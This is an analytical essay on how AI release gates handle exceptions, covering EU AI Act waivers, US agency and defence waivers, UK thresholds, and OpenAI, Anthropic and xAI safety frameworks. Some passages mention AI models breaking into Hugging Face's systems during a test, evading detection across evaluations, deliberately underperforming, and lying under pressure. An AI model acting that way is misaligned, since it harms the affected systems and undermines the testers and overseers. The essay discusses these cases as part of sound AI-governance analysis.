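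Cloudflare had suffered another worldwide outage less than three weeks earlier, also after sending a new configuration everywhere at once. It had begun introducing staged releases for such changes but hadn't finished. In its plan after the second outage, Cloudflare (2026) judged that near-instant deployment was useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". By the spring of 2026, most of its internal configuration changes went out gradually and were withdrawn automatically if something went wrong. Where possible, a system that receives a configuration it can't read now keeps using the last one that worked. This helps with the problem CrowdStrike's customers had, because the machine doesn't need to receive a repair.

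Cloudflare (2026) reports that a change meant to replace a risky manual step with a safer automated one caused another outage on 20 February 2026.

During the two outages of 2025, Cloudflare's security controls also kept staff from reaching the tools they needed for repairs. The company has since built backup access to 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 people practised using it. In a similar drill at the hospital, the night staff would restore the previous version of the assistant while the release pipeline is switched off.

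## Exceptions in law and government policy

The hospital can agree on an emergency path for its own gate, but it can't use that path to skip a check that the law requires. Some laws and government policies contain their own exceptions, which differ in who may grant them, on what grounds and for how long, and in who finds out.

### What the European exception waives

The AI Act's conformity assessment for high-risk systems includes risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. Under Article 43 in the Council of the European Union's text of the Act, suppliers can carry out this assessment themselves for most of the listed high-risk uses. Suppliers of biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official standards or specifications. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an assessment organisation that a national authority has approved.

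Products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, follow the procedure in those laws, which also covers the AI requirements. The hospital's assistant could be both a medical device and a listed use, since the list includes emergency patient triage. In such cases, the procedure in the product's own safety law applies under the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Omnibus.

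A supplier that needs a notified body can usually choose which one, so a supplier that fails at one might try another. This would have the same effect as retesting a bad version until it passes. Article 45 makes this harder by requiring each notified body to tell the others which approvals it has refused, but there is no such record of refusals when a supplier assesses itself.

Article 46 of the EU AI Act allows a system to be used before its assessment is complete. A national market surveillance authority, which supervises products on sale, may permit this for a specific system in its own country if someone makes a justified request. The reasons must be exceptional and concern public security, people's lives and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission lasts for "a limited period", whose length the Act doesn't specify, and the supplier must complete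 the assessment without undue delay.

The authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements, so Article 46 waives the procedure but not the requirements. If a compliant system is stuck in a notified body's six-month queue, the authority can let it into use, which is equivalent to lifting a hold at the hospital's gate. A system that isn't accurate enough to meet the Act's requirements is equivalent to a version that failed at the gate, and the authority can't permit it even during a severe flu outbreak.

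Under Article 46, the authority must conclude that the system complies before the procedure for establishing compliance has finished, but the article doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. For a supplier that would normally assess its own system, requesting the exception may lead to the system's first outside examination. The exception could therefore involve more scrutiny than the ordinary route.

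Police and civil protection authorities may start using a system and request permission during or after its use if there is an urgent and exceptional public security reason or a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to life or physical safety. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop using the system at once and discard all results and outputs.

Discarding outputs can't undo what people have already done with them. Suppose a civil protection agency uses an unassessed system after an earthquake to decide which buildings to search first. If the authority later refuses permission, the agency can delete the ranking, but it will already have searched some buildings too late. The rule should work better when police have collected a list of possible matches but have not yet acted on it.

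The authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states of every permission it grants, but it doesn't have to share sensitive police data. The Commission and the member states have 15 days to object. If the Commission decides that the permission was unjustified, the authority must withdraw it. Article 46 doesn't require the authority to report a refusal, even if the police had already used the system.

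Article 46 does not allow anyone to release a system that the Act prohibits. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus adds a ban on systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome of an image generator, its supplier may release it only with adequate safeguards that "reliably prevent" them. This is a hard condition in law, but the Omnibus does not specify what failure rate would make prevention unreliable.

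### Postponing the rule

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed this to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own safety laws. It explains that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

The Omnibus didn't postpone the part of the Act that contains Articles 43 and 46. The exception therefore applies before the requirements do, and nobody should need it until December 2027.

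The Act covers systems already on the market before the deadline only once their design changes significantly. If a supplier lawfully sold even one unit before the deadline, this exemption also applies to later units of the same type and model. A supplier that sold one copy of a triage system in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design to other hospitals without an assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

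There is a good reason to exempt existing systems, since assessing them all at once would overwhelm the assessors and could take useful tools away from patients. But the exemption gives suppliers a reason to release just before the deadline and to avoid large improvements afterwards. For example, if a supplier redesigned a system and cut the share of urgent messages it misses from 4% to 0.5%, the new version would need a full assessment while the old one stayed exempt.

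This rule change is much broader than an Article 46 exception, which covers one system in one country for a limited time. The change gives every existing high-risk system a reprieve, and suppliers don't have to request or justify it.

Suppliers can also avoid the gate by classifying a system as not high-risk. They may do this even for a listed use if they conclude that the system poses no significant risk of harm. Before release, they must document this assessment and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

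### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The high-risk rules cover particular uses of AI. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, which developers may choose to sign. Signatories must define in advance how they will decide whether each serious risk is acceptable. They set risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and add a safety margin to allow for uncertain test results and for safeguards that people might get around.

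With such a margin, the hospital would need a measured rate below 0.5% to stay within its 1% limit if its test might detect only half of all missed messages. The Code contains no such numbers. Each developer sets its own tiers and margins, usually in the company policies discussed in the next section.

A signatory to the Code may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting or withholding the model, and then reassess the risks. The Code has no waiver for urgency, but a developer under pressure needs one less than the hospital does, because the developer wrote the criteria and can revise them.

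According to the Omnibus, signing a code of practice doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the Act, though developers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

### Waivers at American agencies

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees civilian agencies for the president and sets their rules for AI. It issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarises the memorandum as telling agencies to prioritise innovation, governance and public trust while removing bureaucratic barriers.

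The memorandum replaced several risk levels with a single "high-impact" category. ML Strategies (2025), a consulting firm, explains that this category covers AI whose output is the basis for decisions about matters such as civil rights, housing, credit, employment, and health and safety. If a federal agency ran the hospital, its assistant would probably belong in this category.

Agencies must test high-impact AI systems before use, monitor them, and provide human oversight, among other minimum practices. They had 365 days, until April 2026, to document their compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. An agency must safely stop using a system that doesn't comply unless the agency's chief AI officer waives one or more of the requirements, according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement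 of AI*.

To grant a waiver, the officer must assess the particular system and its context and find in writing that meeting the requirement would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical agency operations.

The first ground would fit a hospital whose current version misses 4% of urgent messages while a better one waits for tests. The officer would have to compare the two risks, a comparison that a fixed limit leaves out. The second ground is looser because it doesn't require the exception to make anyone safer. A manager with a late project could argue that almost any delay impedes critical operations.

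These waivers go further than the European exception because an American officer can waive a requirement itself, including testing before use, while a European authority must still conclude that the system meets the requirements. The officer also belongs to the agency that wants the system, and ML Strategies lists promoting the adoption of AI among the officer's duties. Someone who must both promote AI and decide on waivers may find it hard to refuse a colleague's request.

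Agencies that grant waivers must track them centrally, report them to OMB and release them to the public. OMB's earlier memorandum, M-24-10, issued in 2024 under President Biden, also had waiver processes, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, so both administrations have allowed waivers.

A count of waivers would still be hard to interpret without the number of high-impact systems. Three waivers among 300 such systems would suggest that an agency mostly follows the rules, while three among six would suggest the opposite. An agency could also report no waivers because it had classed very few of its systems as high-impact.

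### Weapons and urgent military need

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most new kinds of autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but cannot waive the required legal review.

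The department's AI strategy of January 2026 put more weight on speed. It created a board to remove barriers to fielding AI, and the board can waive requirements that don't come from statute. Much of the department's testing policy is internal rules of this kind, so the effect on testing depends on which rules the board treats as barriers.

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose a more selective way to allow urgent exceptions. They work at the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, but their framework is a proposal and not military policy. It has five criteria, which they compare to gates:

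- Alignment: the system acts within its commanders' intentions and the rules of engagement.
- Justified confidence: tests in varied conditions show that it works reliably.
- Governance: there is oversight, monitoring and a way to shut it down.
- Data readiness: the training and test data resemble the conditions in which it will operate.
- Human readiness: the people who use it know its limits.

A system should normally satisfy all five criteria. If the need is urgent, the military may field a system that only partly meets one of them, provided the people in charge know about the shortfall and take steps to reduce the danger. In other cases, a low score should stop the release until someone fixes the problem. Browne and Bailey suggest low scores on alignment and confidence as examples.

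The distinction makes sense because people can work around some shortfalls. If developers trained a drone's vision system mostly on daytime images, commanders can forbid its use at night. Such a restriction is much harder to write for a system that sometimes looks for targets outside its authorised area, because nobody knows in advance when it will do so.

But Browne and Bailey don't specify which shortfalls should always stop a release, or what score counts as "partly met". Whoever faces the urgent need would have to decide both, under the pressure that the gate is meant to guard against. A military that adopted the framework could avoid this by deciding beforehand which criteria must always be met and letting commanders make exceptions only to the others.

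Recording the shortfall helps the people who use the system. Browne and Bailey give the example of a system with an unexplained error rate of 1%. The readiness report would record that rate so that planners could allow for it. This protects soldiers only if the report reaches them, and it does not protect civilians, who never see it.

### Approving future versions in advance

A gate that requires a new approval for each version is hard to maintain when updates are frequent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses this with predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer's plan describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, the acceptance criteria for the new version, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can release later versions without a new application,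 as long as they follow the plan.

The plan for the hospital's assistant might allow the supplier to retrain it on recent messages. Each retrained version would have to miss at most 12 of 1,941 new urgent messages. The supplier would choose this limit, but the regulator would approve it before any retrained version had failed, so it could not be chosen to let a failing version pass.

Such a plan reduces the need for exceptions, because a good routine update doesn't have to wait for the regulator. But the plan can only cover changes the supplier foresaw. A switch to a very different language model might fall outside the plan and require a new application, even if the switch was urgent.

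The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after release. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the supplier fixed in advance and described in its technical documentation don't count as substantial. Where suppliers assess their own systems, no outsider approves the list of planned changes. A supplier could describe the changes so broadly that hardly any later version would need a new assessment.

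### A British model with numbers

The AI Act, the Code of Practice and M-25-21 leave it to others to say how accurate a system must be. The British government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) gives figures. CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026) sorts public services into four risk tiers and sets minimum results for each. These are the two strictest tiers:

| Measure | High risk, such as triage | Critical risk, such as safety decisions |
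|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | at least 92% | at least 95%, with a confidence interval |
| Largest gap in accuracy between protected groups | 5 percentage points | 3 percentage points |
| Unsupported claims | at most 2% | at most 1% |
| Correct refusals of unsafe or irrelevant requests | at least 95% | at least 98% |

The hospital's own criterion of 90% correct labels would be too low for either tier. But even an assistant that meets the highest accuracy threshold can miss urgent messages, which is the main danger. If only 2% of messages were urgent, an assistant that marked every message as routine would be 98% accurate and would pass. The gap between groups would probably be small too, because the assistant would fail them all in the same way. The model also calls for expert panels and formal validation at these tiers, which might catch the problem.

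In the critical tier, the team must report a confidence interval, but CDDO doesn't require the whole interval to lie above 95%. A system that gets 190 of 200 test cases right reaches the threshold exactly, though its true accuracy could be as low as about 91%.

CDDO argues that the most common failure in government departments is not deploying AI at all, because nobody knows what is "good enough". Clear numbers should therefore help departments release more systems as well as block bad ones. CDDO gives no data for this claim, but it is plausible, since an official who would be blamed for a bad release can point to a published threshold.

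When a supplier replaces the underlying model, CDDO wants the service to pause until someone has retested it. A critical service stays paused until its senior owner approves the new results. This default would protect the hospital from an unannounced change of model, provided nurses could take over the sorting in the meantime.

Under the governance model from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), departments may set stricter thresholds but need approval from an AI Governance Board to set looser ones. The model includes no grounds or time limit for that approval. It is also inconsistent about who decides on a release. In one passage, a departmental Assurance Board approves it, but in another, the service's senior owner is accountable for the decision and only consults that board. If the two disagreed, each could cite the same document. CDDO calls the model a "reference release",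 so it is unclear whether departments have to follow it.

### Who finds out about an exception

| Rule | Who can grant an exception | Ground | Time limit | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | National market surveillance authority | Exceptional reasons, such as public security or people's lives | A "limited period" | The Commission and other member states |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The agency's chief AI officer | Higher overall risk, or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations | No fixed end | OMB and the public |
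| US Directive 3000.09 | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Urgent military need | No fixed end | No public notice required |
| CDDO's thresholds | AI Governance Board | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

None of these four rules sets a fixed limit on how long an exception can last. The hospital's thirty-day waiver is stricter in this respect. Under all four rules, an exception could be renewed repeatedly, as happened before the Challenger accident.

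American waivers for civilian agencies are the easiest for the public to see, but a citizen who reads about a bad one can only complain. Under Article 46 of the EU AI Act, patients may never learn that their hospital is using a system whose assessment isn't finished, but governments that are informed can object within 15 days, and the Commission can have the permission withdrawn. A better rule would require a published record and let an outside body end the exception.

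EU rules require more disclosure about companies that violate the AI Act than about companies allowed to release a system before finishing its assessment. The Omnibus put the Commission's AI Office in charge of certain systems, including many whose supplier also developed the underlying general-purpose model. When the office finds that a company has violated the Act, it must publish the company's name, the main content of the decision and any penalty. Article 46, which lets authorities permit early release, does not require them to publish the same information about the companies they excuse.

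## What frontier developers' policies require and who has the final say

The European Code of Practice leaves frontier developers to set risk tiers and safety margins in their own policies. Developers also apply and revise these policies themselves, so a company that wants to release a model decides what evidence would stop the release.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's policy began in December 2023 with the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), deals only with "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability thresholds for each of three abilities:

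| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many" well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
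| Self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model that reaches the High threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be good enough.

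Only the last cell gives a measurable rate. OpenAI's example is a generation of progress in four weeks, but that pace has to last several months. At that pace, the company would already have built three more generations in three months. The research-scientist test is meant to give earlier warning, but it has no numerical threshold.

The decision on a model goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version that hardly ever refuses, and compares the scores with "indicative thresholds" set in advance.
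2. A Capabilities Report with the results goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own leaders.
3. The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.
4. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report sets out how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works, and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.
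5. The group recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards.
6. OpenAI's leadership decides.

The three possible recommendations correspond to pass, hold and block. Software could carry out only the comparison in step 1, which isn't enough to decide the outcome because the finding in step 3 also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This makes sense because an automated test can be faulty or too easy, and OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

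The standard for safeguards is looser still. OpenAI sets an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard but doesn't publish them in the framework. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the framework's second version for its clearer structure and for covering misaligned models inside the company. It objects that the sections on safeguards mostly omit the level of assurance required, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

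OpenAI's earlier method was to rerun the capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on. The company rightly dropped this method as flawed, because a model that refuses a standard test question may still answer a more cleverly worded one. But the new method doesn't produce a figure that outsiders can check.

### Who decides at OpenAI

"Leadership" in the framework means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. It can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and it can decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". OpenAI lists "accepting any residual risks" among leadership's final decisions.

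OpenAI's chief executive therefore doesn't need a waiver to release a model against the group's advice. This is an ordinary decision at OpenAI, though it would be an override to release at the hospital.

The board is the only check above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the full board can reverse those decisions. Under the framework's text, a release can go ahead unless the board steps in. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes a stronger power, under which the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval and can halt releases. A right of approval would require the committee to look at every release, which a power to object does not.

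OpenAI's advisory group also reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. Changing a rule should be at least as hard as overriding it, and OpenAI technically meets this standard because both need the same person's approval.

The framework also has a "fast track", which lets the advisory group deal with a report urgently when a risk of severe harm develops quickly. The fast track isn't for urgent releases. OpenAI has no separate procedure for those, and the chief executive's powers make one unnecessary.

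Leaders also depend on the staff who prepare the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### If a rival releases first

OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must then meet three conditions:

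- Lowering the safeguards doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly.
- Its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support this claim.

The argument for the clause is that a terrorist who can already get help from an unprotected model gains little from a second one. This is true if the two models are about equally useful and easy to access, but not if OpenAI's model is better.

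It also works poorly for a danger that comes from the model itself. The risk that a rival's model might escape its developer's control doesn't make an escape by OpenAI's model any less harmful, and the two risks add together. The clause still covers every tracked ability, including self-improvement.

The condition on overall risk is weaker when several companies use the same reasoning. If five developers each lower their safeguards and each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, each can call its own share too small to be meaningful, but together they add five points. The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's does set a minimum, but that minimum depends on the least careful developer.

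Rivals can also influence a decision without the clause, because the advisory group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. This ordinary step doesn't require a public announcement.

### OpenAI's second framework and the promised revision

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The new framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's, which is thousands of deaths.

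The capability thresholds did not fall with it. The two upper tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the wording of High and Critical almost exactly, as does the top tier for cyberattacks. A model that could help someone kill 200 people but does not meet the old description of High would still be in the lowest tier.

The new framework also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had left out of the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The category has no tiers, and OpenAI prefers to monitor for manipulation after release.

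A model reaches the second tier for loss of control if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Such a model might be able to hide the ability that testers are looking for. When a model underperforms on purpose, the Preparedness Framework calls for finding a test that overcomes this or assuming a cautious upper bound. A low score alone therefore shouldn't place a model in the lowest tier.

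OpenAI reports that when it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as having crossed it, even without direct evidence. This sensible rule resembles failing closed, though it leads to stronger safeguards and not necessarily to a block. If the residual risk is still too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model without further measures. Its legal department oversees changes to the policy, and material changes go to two boards. OpenAI publishes its reasons for an update within 30 days after making it, so the public can't object beforehand.

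In the 2025 text of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let other work continue. Whether this satisfied the rule to halt development depends on whether those controls counted as a Critical standard, which was for OpenAI to decide.

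Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite. OpenAI made the change because training and testing had themselves become dangerous. In July, during a test, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule that applies mainly to release takes effect too late to prevent such an incident.

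OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company gave Astra the Critical designation on 1 September. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for it.

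By November, a model needed a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another to reach the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every deployment in scope. If OpenAI chose "may" deliberately, the group has lost some of its role, but the wording of a blog post is weak evidence of that.

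### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a stronger default than OpenAI's because it committed the company to pause if safeguards fell behind. However, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an emergency, if a reckless actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help defend against it. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible.

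Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, kept an exception but made it easier to invoke. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's contribution to the danger would be small. It would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. This exception has the same weakness as OpenAI's clause, and Anthropic could use it even if nobody was under attack.

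Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, made the final decisions. They could also approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance as the required safeguards but were quicker to introduce. They informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. The board had to approve changes to the policy, so the two executives had less control over its rules than OpenAI's chief executive had over OpenAI's.

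The rules changed often. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from 2026. Some changes followed lapses. In the policy's first year, the company finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the next version allowed six months. The company also found that some tests were not designed to establish the policy's sixfold safety buffer, because nobody knew how to predict such a buffer with confidence.

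Anthropic disclosed these lapses itself and argued that rushing tests makes them worse. That argument is reasonable, and a three-day delay is trivial. But Anthropic also concluded that its policy needed more flexibility, and each time it loosens the policy, future lapses become less likely to count as breaches.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the threats that the company's stricter security standard, ASL-3, must protect against. The standard had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control, but the new version exempted all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic applied the standard to a model for the first time later that month. The original requirement may have been unrealistic, but the timing is awkward because Anthropic relaxed it just before having to meet it.

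### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Semafor reported that under the third version, released in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic sets out its own plans in a public roadmap. The roadmap's goals are not "hard commitments", but the company promises to grade its progress openly. It also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months.

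One of the three reasons Anthropic gives is that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A laboratory trial with human participants could settle the question, but it takes so long that more powerful models are available by the time it ends. The trial Anthropic supported also produced ambiguous results.

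The other two reasons concern governments. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade them and other companies to act, but it mostly didn't. Anthropic also concluded that no company could implement some of the strictest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

A critic can reply that a pledge to pause matters only when pausing is hard. If Anthropic drops the pledge once the safeguards become too hard to put in place, competitors and governments had no reason to rely on it. Anthropic answers that it could have kept the policy's old form by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have betrayed the policy's purpose. That is a good argument for weakening a rule openly instead of quietly, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't keep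 the pledge and accept the pause.

Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which makes pausing optional where it used to be required. Version 3.2 restored some outside scrutiny. According to Anthropic, it lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. These reviews can give the Trust more information, but they don't give it a veto.

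The new policy still has thresholds, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated ones for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary that relies on the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November. It also reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

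### How a threshold can have two readings

The wording of a threshold can be as uncertain as the evidence that gave Anthropic trouble with biology. Version 3.0 of its policy set a threshold for AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the speed of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power is the main limit on progress, doubling researchers' productivity could speed up progress by only a fifth, so a model could cross the productivity threshold while remaining far below the one for speed. Anthropic chose the speed of progress in version 3.1, which is harder to reach in this case.

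The attack on Hugging Face led to a public dispute over whether the models involved had already met OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog called the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that "a plain reading of it would say yes", because the models had worked alone for a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions. In August, OpenAI said it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

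Both sides could defend their reading. The threshold requires either attacks on "many" hardened critical systems or "novel strategies" against hardened targets, and one successful break-in doesn't establish how many systems count as "many" or what counts as "novel". A company in this position can choose the cautious reading, as both companies say they have sometimes done. But a rule gives little protection if it is strict only when a company chooses to read it that way.

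### Policies with numbers

The risk management framework that xAI, the developer of Grok, published in August 2025 sets two numerical thresholds, which remove doubt about whether a model passes. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. It must also be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

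Anyone with the test questions could check these limits. If a model answered none of 59 restricted queries, that would be enough to show a rate below 5% with 95% confidence. But a model within the limits may still be unsafe. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who rephrases a request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer. The answer rate also doesn't measure how useful the answers are, so a model that could guide a novice through every step would pass at 4%, and one that knows nothing useful about pathogens would fail at 6%.

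xAI's limit on dishonesty is so loose that a model could lie in 49% of the MASK test cases and still pass. Even a strict limit would leave a gap, because a model that is honest on MASK might act against its developer's wishes when it has tools and a reason to use them. xAI's numbers are true thresholds, but they apply to behavior that is easier to measure than the danger itself.

OpenAI ran into a similar difficulty when it proposed a numerical measure for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model was about to cross a set level. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would help to define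 the levels, alongside other tests:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens (the words or pieces of words into which the model divides the text), and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better models have lower perplexity, and a perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

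Perplexity depends on how a model divides the text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, so that −Σ ln pᵢ is 230 for both. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their perplexities are about 10 and 4.6. The second looks far more capable, although both predict the passage equally well.

According to InfoCom, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity misses gains from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI published because they come from its own internal code. A perplexity limit would be precise, but a developer could stay within it and still make a model much more dangerous.

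The proposal does not specify how it would be enforced. Altman and Brockman want common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published his own proposals for legislation a few hours earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back (Amodei, 2026). Both companies have in effect accepted that a voluntary threshold is hard to keep while rivals ignore it.

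### Gates or procedures?

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, has the same basic form as OpenAI's and Anthropic's early policies. It describes "critical capability levels", uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one, and leaves the company's own governance bodies to decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

Outside assessments have found such frameworks weak. A December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to set numerical limits on the risk they would tolerate, or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. The study scored only written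 policies, so a careful company with a vague policy would score poorly.

In "The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices" (2025), Coggins and colleagues sorted the framework's statements by whether they demand, encourage, allow or refuse an action. They concluded that the framework allows the chief executive to release even very dangerous systems. Its decision-making appendix supports this, although the board can reverse the chief executive's decision. The title's claim is about guarantees, however, and OpenAI did carry out many of the practices in 2026.

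A useful way to tell a gate from a procedure is to ask which breaches an outsider with all the company's records could prove.

| Policy | Who decides on a release | What an outsider could prove | What would remain a matter of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's gate | The rule | A miss rate above the limit | Whether 1% is the right limit |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Chief executive, unless the board reverses the decision | A missing Capabilities Report | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
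| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A decision without the required report | Whether a model had passed a threshold |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 and later | The company, with outside review in some cases | A late Risk Report | Whether progress towards a goal was good enough |
| xAI, 2025 | The company | An answer rate of 5% or more | Whether the rate reflects the danger |

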